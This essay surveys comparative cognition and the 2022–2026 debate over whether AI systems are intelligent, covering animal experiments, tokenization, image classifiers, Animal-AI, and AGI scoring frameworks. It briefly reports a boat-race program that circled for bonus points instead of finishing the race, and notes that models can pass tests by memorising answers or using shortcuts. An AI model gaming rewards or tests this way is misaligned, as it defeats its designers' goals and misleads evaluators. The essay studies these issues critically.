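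The proposal rests on what Voudouris and colleagues call the cognition thesis: that cognition can arise in systems with very different structures if their parts are arranged in the right way. They think this thesis underlies the spread of the word "cognition" from primates and birds to insects and octopuses, and then to bacteria, plants and slime moulds, with computers as the next candidate.

The preprint *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* expresses the hope that comparative experiments will test the thesis, but these can test only part of it, because they can't settle which definition of cognition to use. The preprint leaves open whether cognition is computation over representations, information processing or something that emerges from a complex system. The history also supports the thesis less than it seems to, since biologists often counted bacteria as cognitive by adopting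 a broad definition.

*Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a hostile 2026 article, argues that combining the two fields could give the worst of both, because psychology has weak theoretical foundations and AI has a history of mistaking its artefacts for theories of cognition, or even for minds. That is a fair warning to anyone who gives a chatbot an IQ test and reports the score. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly argues that a test that works well for people may not work for a machine that can pass it by memorising answers or exploiting shortcuts. But the 2025 proposal is largely a set of precautions against this mistake.

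### A treat that moves out of sight

Object permanence is the ability to keep track of an object after it disappears from view. In a standard test for dogs, an experimenter puts a treat in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. The dog should then look behind the screen.

According to Voudouris and colleagues, early studies concluded that dogs lacked object permanence because they did badly on this test, and later research found that the dogs were following the container instead of the treat. However, in *Search behavior of dogs (Canis familiaris) in invisible displacement problems*, Gagnon and Doré (1993) recall showing a year earlier that dogs could solve the problem, though with more errors than when the dogs saw the object go behind the screen. In the 2000s, other researchers found that the dogs might have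 been using the position of the container or the experimenter as a clue.

In 2009 psychologists tried a version without the moving container. They fixed a box to each end of a beam nearly two metres long, put food in one box while a dog watched, and turned the beam. When nothing moved, the 34 pet dogs in the study found the food 94% of the time. Dogs that saw the beam make a half-turn failed to find it, but those that saw a quarter-turn succeeded. Dogs failed when a screen hid the quarter-turn, so they weren't finding the food by smell.

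Dogs also succeeded when the beam stayed still and their owners led them halfway round it. The experimenters attributed the dogs' failure after a half-turn of the beam to the scene looking just as it did before, with an empty box where the full one had been. Anyone who had run only that test would have concluded that dogs can't follow a hidden object.

*Now You See It, Now You Don't*, a 2016 article by Thomas Zentall and Kristina Pattison, adds evidence that doesn't depend on searching. Dogs looked longer when a screen seemed to pass through an object behind it, or when an object came out from behind a screen in a different colour or size. Human infants show a similar gap between looking and searching. *The Effects of Visual Discriminability and Rotation Angle on 30-Month-Olds' Search Performance* describes an experiment in which babies of three and a half months expected a hidden box to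 stop a rotating screen. But children don't pass the search test with the moving container until about age two.

Long looks alone are weak evidence of object permanence, because an animal may stare at anything odd. But looking and searching tests make different demands on a dog, so success at both is harder to explain without object permanence.

### How a language model receives a number

Before a language model processes text, software divides it into tokens, which are groups of characters that the model treats as single symbols. Common numbers such as 99 and 100 have their own tokens, while longer numbers may be split into several.

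Suppose someone asks the model to add 1234567 and 89012, and the software cuts each number into groups of three digits, starting from the left. The model receives 123, 456, 7 and 890, 12. The groups don't line up, since the 7 contains only units while the 12 includes a ten. If the software starts from the right, the model receives 1, 234, 567 and 89, 012. It can then add 567 and 012 to get 579, add 234 and 89 to get 323, and put the 1 in front to get 1,323,579.

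Voudouris and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse, in which grouping digits from the right greatly improved the arithmetic of leading language models. They conclude that the models could do arithmetic and that the usual way of splitting numbers had limited their performance. The result shows that many of the errors did not come from a general inability to add, but it doesn't show what method the models used or whether that method would work for numbers of any length. Testing the models on longer sums would help answer the second question.

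In 2026 the problem matters less in practice, because a language model can write and run a short program to do the sum. A correct answer then shows that the model can use a program to add, as a person can use a calculator, but shows little about whether it can add unaided.

### Cats with elephant skin

Image classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples to name what is in a picture. One standard collection of these examples, ImageNet, has 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories. By the late 2010s some classifiers were about as accurate as people on ordinary photographs, and many researchers wrongly supposed that they recognised objects in much the same way as people do.

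In 2018 researchers in Tübingen made pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People nearly always classified such a picture as a cat, while standard classifiers usually classified it as an elephant. Ordinary photographs could not have revealed this difference, because things shaped like cats normally have cat fur. Later networks, trained on far more images, came much closer to people on this test.

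Classifiers could also mistake a picture for something entirely different after a change too slight for a person to notice. Some of these changes caused such mistakes with almost any photograph.

Voudouris and colleagues compare these classifiers to Clever Hans, the horse that got sums right by reading his questioners' movements. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a similar argument by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, who say the evidence that networks recognise objects the way people do is remarkably weak. They want severe tests, meaning tests that a network would probably fail unless it saw objects the way people do.

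Yet an experiment on altered pictures can also be used to defend the networks. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained networks entirely on altered pictures, each labelled with the wrong answer that the alteration was designed to produce. The networks still classified ordinary pictures well. When the researchers instead took training pictures and removed the features that made networks easy to fool, networks trained on them did worse on ordinary pictures. The faint patterns in the altered pictures were apparently real regularities in photographs that people don't notice.

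Voudouris and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that classifiers rely on superficial features, while Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, cites it as a reason to doubt that the classifiers' answers are mistakes. Both can be partly right. The experiment is good evidence that the networks don't see as people do, but using a pattern that people miss isn't unintelligent in itself. Buckner suggests that AlphaFold, the program that outdid specialists at predicting protein shapes, may have used such patterns, but he grants that altered pictures are still a security threat.

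### An inflated picture of people

More broadly, Buckner complains that critics judge machines against an exaggerated view of human abilities, a mistake Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". Animal researchers have made the same mistake, for example by testing children on the lap of someone they know but chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas.

Critics often say that neural networks need far more examples than people do. AlphaGo played more than 100 million games against itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that people undercount the examples humans learn from. If a baby plays with a new toy for ten minutes, most people would count that as one example. But human vision takes in at least ten images a second, or 6,000 in ten minutes, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep.

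Lee Sedol would have had to replay each of his games 2,000 times to match AlphaGo's training. Nobody knows how often a Go player's brain replays a game, so Buckner has shown that the gap is hard to measure but hasn't shown that it is small.

Another criticism is that programs collect rewards without doing what their designers wanted. One program meant to win a boat race went round in circles instead, picking up bonus points and never finishing. Buckner points out that people do this too. Some players of the video game *Fallout 4* spent twelve hours at a stretch building and dismantling copper statues for a few points each time, and nobody concludes that they had misunderstood the game. But a player can usually say what else the game is for and go back to playing it normally, and nothing in the boat's behaviour suggests that the program could do either.

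Buckner also answers the complaint that nobody can see why a network decides as it does, by showing how poorly people know their own reasons. In some experiments, people choose one of several options and the experimenter secretly hands them another. Most then explain why they "chose" it. These replies remove some bad reasons for saying that networks are nothing like people, but they don't establish a similarity, and Buckner doesn't claim they do. He sets aside language, causal reasoning and the transfer of skills to very different tasks.

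### Animal experiments in a video game

In 2017 Hernández-Orallo, who had earlier designed the C-Test, argued for measuring the abilities of AI systems instead of their success at particular tasks. Two years later he and others released Animal-AI, a simulated laboratory based on experiments with animals. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes an arena with walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks, in which an agent has to collect green and yellow balls and avoid red ones. In one task, a ball rolls behind a wall while the lights are out. In another, the agent can push either of two blocks, one of which would knock the ball into a trap.

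There are 900 tasks, in ten levels. More than 60 teams entered a competition in 2019 without having seen them. The researchers later worked out where some other programs would have placed:

| Program | How it chose its actions | Place out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Trrrrr | Customised version of PPO, a standard method of learning from rewards; 70 million training steps | 1 |
| ironbar | Another customised PPO; 20 million steps | 2 |
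| Dreamer-v3 | Learned a model of its surroundings; 25 million steps | 25 |
| Heuristic agent | Rules written by a programmer; no training | 27 |
| Random agent | Chance | 60 |
| PPO | Ordinary version; 25 million steps | 61 |

Customised versions of PPO, an algorithm that learns from rewards, came first and second in the competition. The ordinary version did slightly worse than chance, even though it had trained on one variant of every task, which the entrants could not do. Anyone who had tested only the ordinary version might have decided that learning from rewards was no use for these tasks.

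In a separate test, a tree dropped ten pieces of food, and an agent had to gather them before time ran out. The heuristic agent did not learn. It headed for any food it detected and, when it got stuck, went forwards and to the left or right at random. Dreamer-v3 has about 200 million adjustable numbers and learns to predict what will happen next. Their scores over 100 rounds did not differ significantly. Similar scores from two species of bird would not show whether only one of them had learned.

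Fifty-nine children aged six to ten played 40 of the tasks. The children did better overall, but the two winning programs beat them at simply finding food. Causal reasoning, keeping track of hidden objects and judging quantities were hard for both the children and the programs.

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave the same 40 tasks to three language models that accept images: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model attempted each task three times. The models passed some of the easiest tasks but very few of the harder ones, and the children clearly outperformed the models. Adding a worked example with pictures made little difference overall.

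These models played under constraints that the children didn't have. A child could steer from moment to moment, while a model wrote a short list of commands and received one picture after carrying them out. A model that turned all the way round could therefore miss a ball to its side. It was also limited to 30 lists of commands per task and had no memory of earlier tasks, whereas the children could learn as they went. Mecattaf and colleagues point out all of this, and say only that the models "may" lack the children's common sense about the physical world.

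That caution looks wise after ARC-AGI-3, where a model scored much higher when it could carry its reasoning forward from move to move. But the ARC games take place on flat grids, so the best models' success at them doesn't show how well a current model would navigate the arena.

### Which words to use for a machine

A researcher whose program passes one of these tests still has to describe what the program did. In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Shevlin and Halina (2019) worry about "rich psychological concepts" such as awareness, perception, agency and theory of mind. They see little risk in words such as "memory", which has a separate technical meaning in computing, or "learning", which is broad enough for both psychology and AI.

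Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals, knowledge and beliefs to others. In a typical test, someone puts an object in one place and leaves, someone else moves it, and the subject has to predict where the first person will look. In 2018 Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues built a neural network, ToMnet, that passed a test like this in a simple grid world after training only on the behaviour of other agents. Shevlin and Halina say psychologists would call this reading behaviour rather than attributing beliefs. They still find the result valuable because psychologists had long suspected that an animal could pass the test by reading behaviour, but could not prove it without knowing everything the animal had learned.

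They give three reasons to use these words carefully. Scientists who study animals have argued for decades about what evidence the words require, and AI researchers who ignore those arguments will be misunderstood. Many of the words also carry moral weight, so calling a program an agent with motives may suggest that it has responsibilities or deserves consideration. Finally, a familiar word can hide what is new about a system. A vision system that beats doctors at reading some scans but mistakes a toaster for an emu may need a word other than "perception".

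Their examples do not include "intelligence" or "cognition", and they write of "biological intelligences" and of the "cognitive systems" that AI researchers build. But "intelligence" meets their criteria fairly well, since people have argued about it for over a century and it is a term of praise. "Cognition" in the broad sense is more like "learning", and in the narrow sense is nearly as loaded as "theory of mind".

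### Should the simpler explanation win?

Morgan's Canon is the rule that observers should choose the lower mental process if it could fairly explain what an animal did. Many researchers still follow a version of it in which they assume associative learning explains the behaviour unless someone can rule it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several reasons why philosophers have turned against this.

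Explanations can be simple in different ways. Chimpanzees might predict each other by learned rules about behaviour, or by understanding something about others' minds. The first explanation seems simpler, but Tomasello and Call object that it needs a new rule for almost every experiment, while the second covers them all with one idea. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that a preference for simplicity makes sense only against background assumptions about the particular case, so there is no general rule for which kind of simplicity should count.

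Adrian Currie reads the Canon as advice to expect traits that are ancient or evolve easily, because those are likely to be widespread. That is a sensible reason to consider associative learning when a crow solves a puzzle, but it doesn't apply to a language model, which did not inherit its abilities from earlier animals. For a language model, the obvious rival explanation is that it saw the answers in its training text. Researchers should take that explanation seriously because they know how developers train language models, and they can test it by asking new questions. Memorising isn't always simpler, though. Block's imaginary machine used a crude method of conversation, looking up its replies in a table, but the table had to be impossibly large.

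The same standard of evidence can therefore apply to animals, machines and people, even if the starting assumptions differ. In practice people get easier treatment. If a student fails a test, the examiner wonders whether they were tired or misread the question, but commentators often take a language model's failure as proof that it lacks the ability. Shettleworth, who is wary of crediting animals with human-like thought, thinks psychologists should be warier about people too, because simple and unconscious processes explain more of human behaviour than most people think.

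How much evidence to demand also depends on the consequences of being wrong. In 2013 lawyers asked a New York court to make the owner of Tommy, a chimpanzee kept alone in a shed, justify holding him captive. They relied partly on research into what chimpanzees can understand. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that scientists should consider the consequences of being wrong when they advise on animal welfare. Those consequences may be a good reason to treat Tommy better before the evidence is complete, but they don't make any explanation of his behaviour more likely to be true.

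In 2022 Alex Taylor and colleagues suggested a more promising approach, which is to study an animal's whole pattern of errors, limits and biases, which they call its signature, as well as whether it succeeds. When there is only one right answer, very different processes can reach it, but they are less likely to go wrong in the same way. Peter Battaglia and colleagues had already used this kind of evidence in a computer model of how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. The model reproduced people's illusions and biases as well as their correct judgements, which is much better evidence than a high score that it works as people do.

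The method is harder to use with language models. They learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up human mistakes from it. An error they share with people is therefore weaker evidence of a shared process than the same error in a crow.

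## Language models and the dispute over the word intelligence, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. A few months later, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski wrote that it was as if a space alien had suddenly appeared and could talk to people. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes his question about such chatbots: "if it's not human intelligence, what is the nature of their intelligence?"

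People have given conflicting answers ever since. Some disagree about what language models can do, while others agree about that but disagree about whether to call it intelligence. Better tests could settle only the first kind of disagreement.

### What 303 researchers meant by "intelligence"

Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues asked researchers how they used the word "intelligence" (*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, 2025). They distributed a questionnaire through mailing lists and social media, and 303 people completed it. The respondents came from machine learning, linguistics, neuroscience and other fields, and the largest group worked in natural language processing.

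Højer and colleagues condensed Legg and Hutter's seventy-odd definitions, along with other literature, into ten criteria. Respondents ticked the criteria relevant to their own idea of intelligence, then those they thought current systems based on language models lacked.

| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in the systems of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
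| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Gaining knowledge | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Achieving goals | 55% | 32% |
| Interacting with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Having a body | 23% | 53% |

The questionnaire explained generalisation as handling new types of data and situations, and adaptability as making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks. The two are nearly the same, and people who ticked one tended to tick the other. Both describe behaviour, whereas reasoning, which the questionnaire explained as logical inference, is a process, so most respondents apparently wanted some cognition in the narrow sense as well.

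About 29% of respondents agreed that current systems were intelligent, and about 40% expected future systems built on similar technology to be. About 56% of students called current systems intelligent, while 77% of senior researchers would not. The two groups chose similar criteria for intelligence, which suggests that they disagreed more about the systems than about the word. This isn't conclusive, because two people who both chose "reasoning" may disagree about what counts as reasoning.

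For another question, respondents ticked the items they considered intelligent on a list of living things and machines. Nearly everyone ticked humans. Fewer people ticked language-model systems than ants, and fewer still ticked amoebas. These results show how many people would call each item intelligent, not how intelligent they thought it was. They are also hard to reconcile with the criteria, since hardly anyone credits ants with deduction. Perhaps people apply "intelligent" more readily to animals than to machines. Højer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may use the word differently for different things.

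The respondents were volunteers, mostly academics and mostly employed in Europe and North America, so the percentages may not hold for researchers in general. Another 86 people started the questionnaire but did not finish it, and many of them stopped after the questions about themselves. Højer and colleagues suspect that even researchers interested in intelligence find it hard to say what they mean by it, although people also abandon questionnaires for reasons unrelated to the topic.

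In the column of missing abilities, 47% left the box for a body empty, though a chatbot plainly has no body. An empty box therefore doesn't show that someone thought the systems had the ability.

Much of the factual disagreement has since disappeared. The four abilities that respondents most often thought the systems lacked were reasoning, planning, adaptability and generalisation. By late 2026 the best models could work out the rules and goals of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 and plan their way through them, and AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These achievements count as adapting, planning and reasoning under the questionnaire's short definitions. Anyone who still denies that the systems reason must mean more by "reasoning" than drawing logical inferences. It is harder to say how far the systems generalise, because success in one new situation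 leaves many others untested.

### A score for general intelligence

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain. Legg came up with the term independently in 2001, as a title for a book.

Many later definitions of AGI refer to cognition. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind described AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The word "cognitive" excludes physical tasks such as lifting boxes. It also distinguishes these definitions from commercial ones, such as the threshold of $100 billion in profit that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues object to commercial definitions because the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

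Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a descendant of Spearman's work that psychologists developed over a century by analysing correlations between mental tests. The theory places *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares Hendrycks and colleagues' list of abilities with an earlier version of the theory that had sixteen broad abilities, and finds that the list omits six physical or sensory ones.

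They kept ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and scored two of OpenAI's models.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
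| Working memory | Add a number to a short list and reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Recall an address the user gave earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the way through a picture of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
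| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The examples only illustrate the tasks. Testers are supposed to use the best tests they can find and judge the results themselves, so two testers could give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise rewording questions, in case a developer has trained the model on the originals.

The totals depend heavily on the weights. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted for 20% and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5 would score 74%. If storing memories counted for 30% and the other nine shared the rest equally, it would score 44%. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable, but they chose equal ones to reward breadth. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total, because a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything from one day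 to the next.

GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories raises the question of what counts as memory. A language model can use whatever is in the text it is currently processing, but it doesn't normally go on learning after its training ends. Engineers compensate by giving it very long texts or letting it search through files. Hendrycks and colleagues call these methods "capability contortions", which hide a weakness without removing it. They expect the use of very long texts to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience, and that prediction can be tested. But if an agent that kept good notes performed as well as a colleague who remembers, people could still disagree about whether it had long-term memory or only a good filing system. Philosophers have the same disagreement in the older debate over the extended mind, about whether a notebook can be part of a person's memory.

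In August 2026 the definition's website, run by Hendrycks and colleagues, still listed scores for only these two models. The 57% is therefore the score of a 2025 system, and is little guide to how the best systems of December 2026 would score.

### Cognition as a list of abilities

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues published their own framework, developed at Google DeepMind. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

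Burnell and colleagues would give people and AI systems the same tasks under the same conditions. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and a system's result for each faculty would be the percentage of these adults it outperforms. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only of imaginary systems because they think there are too few good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to create tests.

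Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is a stricter test for a system than it may seem. Half of all people score above the median on any one faculty, but most score above it on some and below it on others. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would score above it on all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share would be higher, but still well below half.

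Legg helped develop this framework. In 2007 he and Hutter had left cognition out of their definition of intelligence because they cared only about results. The new framework includes cognition, but still describes each faculty by what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. Memory, for instance, is keeping track of information over time by any means. Neisser had used "cognition" to mean the processes behind behaviour, whereas here it means a set of abilities that testers measure by behaviour. If general intelligence then means doing well at cognitive tasks, hardly anything distinguishes the two words.

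Burnell and colleagues don't quite manage to leave process out, because they say in their appendix that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning. If one system applied logic and another matched patterns to reach the same valid conclusions, a tester who looked only at their results could not tell which was reasoning.

They also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about tools. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. But they acknowledge that if a model can search the internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches, not what it remembers. Their partial solution is to give the human participants the same tools.

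### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without consulting the research on human intelligence tests. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception, since they borrow a theory of human abilities. But as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, evidence that a test works in people can't show that it measures the same property in a machine.

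Psychologists group mental tests into broad abilities because people who do well on one test in a group tend to do well on the others. In the scheme used here, working memory includes holding on to words, sounds and images. GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text and none with sound. Its working memory score of 4 out of 10 describes neither result, and GPT-5 may not have a single working memory ability that the score could measure.

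Researchers could instead give many AI models the same tests and look for correlations among the scores. However, Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which the abilities of AI systems rose together with the amount of computing used to train them. A general factor among models might therefore reflect little more than their developers' budgets, much as a general factor among mice might reflect hunger.

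This dispute is mostly about facts. Enough testing could show whether the ten human groupings reappear in machines, but not that they are the right ten. A well-educated blind adult could not get full marks for vision, yet nobody would conclude that this person lacked general intelligence.

### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

In early February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in the journal *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. Others had made the claim before, including in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, which compares language models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was very slow by later standards but already general-purpose.

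Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Johnson, who wrote about the argument for the University of California, explains that they look for breadth across many subjects and real depth in each. They don't require perfection or mastery of everything, because no person has either. They also don't require a system to work like a human brain or to surpass people.

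The paper sorts the evidence of intelligence into three levels: holding an ordinary conversation, doing expert work such as winning gold medals in olympiads, and making revolutionary discoveries. It judges that the best models have reached the first two, and that few humans reach the third. It also argues that we shouldn't need to look inside machines before calling them intelligent, since we don't look inside other people's heads.

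Chen and colleagues respond to several objections. They accept that language models wait for somebody to give them a task, but reply that "intelligence does not require autonomy", in a passage that Daily Nous quotes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* They imagine the Oracle of Delphi as a system that answers every question accurately but speaks only when asked. To the objection that models have no bodies, they reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio.

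Philosophers and others responded to the article in the comments on Daily Nous. Martin Peterson found it fairly convincing, but Will Conner did not. Conner suggested that a *general* intelligence must form new goals in new situations and adapt as it pursues them, and said that the oracle and the alien show at most that something can be intelligent without doing this, not that it can be generally intelligent.

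Both sides agree that somebody has to set a model to work, so they mainly disagree about the word "general". The dispute is also partly factual, because a system without goals of its own might adapt poorly. The best models' success at working out the goals of the games in ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against that.

Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues' definition of general intelligence seems to shift. They first define it by the tasks humans can do, but when critics bring up controlling a body, which humans can do, they call that requirement biased towards humans. Whether this is inconsistent depends on what "cognitive" means. Guiding a hand towards a cup takes perception and continual correction, so it is a cognitive task in the broad sense, and a model without a body fails it. It isn't a cognitive task in the narrow sense, so failing it doesn't count against the model. The definition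 of general intelligence is therefore ambiguous because it relies on the word "cognitive".

Elisa Freschi objected to how Chen and colleagues treated learning, because a child picks up a language from far less speech than a model needs in text. Chen and colleagues had replied that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a single year. The two are equally skilled at chess, but Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, which makes the faster learner more intelligent. The two sides can therefore accept the same facts about training and still disagree.

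### The table and the fruit

The philosopher Tim Maudlin uses an enormous look-up table, like the one in Block's argument, to argue that no behavioural definition of intelligence can be right. When someone mentioned how well a machine might perform, Maudlin answered that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce good replies without being larger than the universe.

That answer assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The table can't show that a particular system lacks intelligence, and a language model is far too small to be such a table.

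Maudlin's other argument is better. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple in a shop grew on a tree. A shopper who knows that someone has been making convincing artificial fruit should look harder, and it isn't prejudiced to do so. Similarly, an exam result is good evidence about a person partly because we know so much about people. A machine has a very different history, so its clever answers are weaker evidence of whatever usually accompanies such answers in people. They may still be strong evidence once researchers have tested the machine in enough other ways.

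Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim in *Nature* to functionalism, which holds that a mental state is whatever does a certain job, regardless of what it is made of. But a functionalist needn't accept good behaviour as proof of a mental state, because most versions of the theory are about jobs done inside the system, and a system that looks up its replies does almost none of them.

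Kenny Easwaran questions the word "general". Turing showed that one computer can be universal, meaning it can run any program that any other computer can. Easwaran suspects that people have mixed this idea with human intelligence and come to imagine a mind that could handle anything. The comparison with ENIAC seems to rest on that mistake, because a computer that can run any program still needs someone to write the program. Easwaran thinks people are more general than thermostats and most bacteria. But there may be no answer to whether people are more general than some AI systems, since each can do many things the other can't.

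In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus accused Chen and colleagues of changing what AGI means. They said AGI originally meant flexible and reliable performance in new situations, not high marks on well-known tests. They also argued that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In one comparison, language models often agreed with people about how reliable a news source was, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts.

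This evidence is useful because it predicts where models and people will differ. Some of their other evidence is out of date. They wrote that models struggle with long chains of reasoning, but by late 2026 AI agents were often finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their appeal to history doesn't support their argument about process either, because Legg and Hutter's definition, which they cite for the original standard, ignores process.

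In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a philosophers' thread at Leiter Reports, the host also reports that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, which researchers can check. Judges have reasons that they don't write down, and those reasons are missing from the written decisions used to train a model. If so, training on more of the same text won't close the gap, whether or not people call the models intelligent.

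A commenter there compares "intelligence" to "game", a word people use without trouble although, as Wittgenstein argued, no single definition fits every game. If aliens arrived whose favourite pastime was staring at a rock, people could argue endlessly about whether this was a game while agreeing on everything the aliens did. The commenter would make new categories instead. Another commenter asks what "it" refers to in the question "Is it intelligent?", since it could be one conversation, one version of a model or all the software running at once.

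### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that if people and machines have different strengths, it may be a mistake to ask which is ahead. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Their definition is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they don't think anyone can combine the results into one score without choosing arbitrary weights. For any formula that scores a system, they say, another that is about equally plausible will give it a very different score. GPT-5's score of 57%, which becomes 74% or 44% with other weights, supports their claim.

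GPT-5 can still be compared with GPT-4, because it did at least as well on every one of the ten abilities and so ranks higher however they are weighted. When each side is better at something, the ranking depends on the weights. GPT-5 has more factual knowledge than almost any adult but a worse memory of the previous day. More precise measurements would not show whether GPT-5 or the adult was more intelligent overall.

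Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours, and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. The resemblance can be in what a system does or in how it does it. An octopus is stranger than a dog, but like us it has to find food and a mate. AI systems share neither our evolution nor our needs, so they will probably be stranger still and fail where we don't expect it.

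One critic in the Leiter thread describes such a failure. When asked for a picture of a possum with its body parts labelled, the image models of the time drew a good possum but placed the labels almost at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. No child who could draw that well would do this. On a single scale of intelligence, the mistake would seem to put the models below the child. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would say that it shows a blind spot and isn't evidence about the models' other abilities. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions. Falling for them might look ridiculous to a creature that didn't, but we don't take it as proof that we lack general intelligence.

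The same reasoning applies to successes. Some language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but this doesn't show what else they can do, any more than correct sums show what else an adding machine can do. Sceptics who cite the possum and enthusiasts who cite the IQ score both treat one result as representative of the rest.

This could become too easy an excuse, since a defender could attribute any failure to strangeness. Chilson and Schwitzgebel guard against that by limiting the point to failures on one or a few tasks. A system that failed at many unrelated things would have a narrow range, and so less general intelligence by their own definition. The excuse also doesn't help anyone who needs the picture labelled. Burnell and colleagues similarly insist that tests of cognitive abilities can't replace testing a system on the job it will do.

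How closely a machine's abilities go together is a question of fact, but the answer does not settle whether to call a very uneven set of them "human-level". *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply to the article in *Nature*, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag" of abilities and says that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another.

How people picture intelligence can still affect what they expect of AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel take up the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning against assuming that AI must become just like us before it can surpass us. An AI system could outdo people at most things while remaining worse than a child at a few, and someone waiting for it to catch up on those few might not notice that it had surpassed people at the rest.
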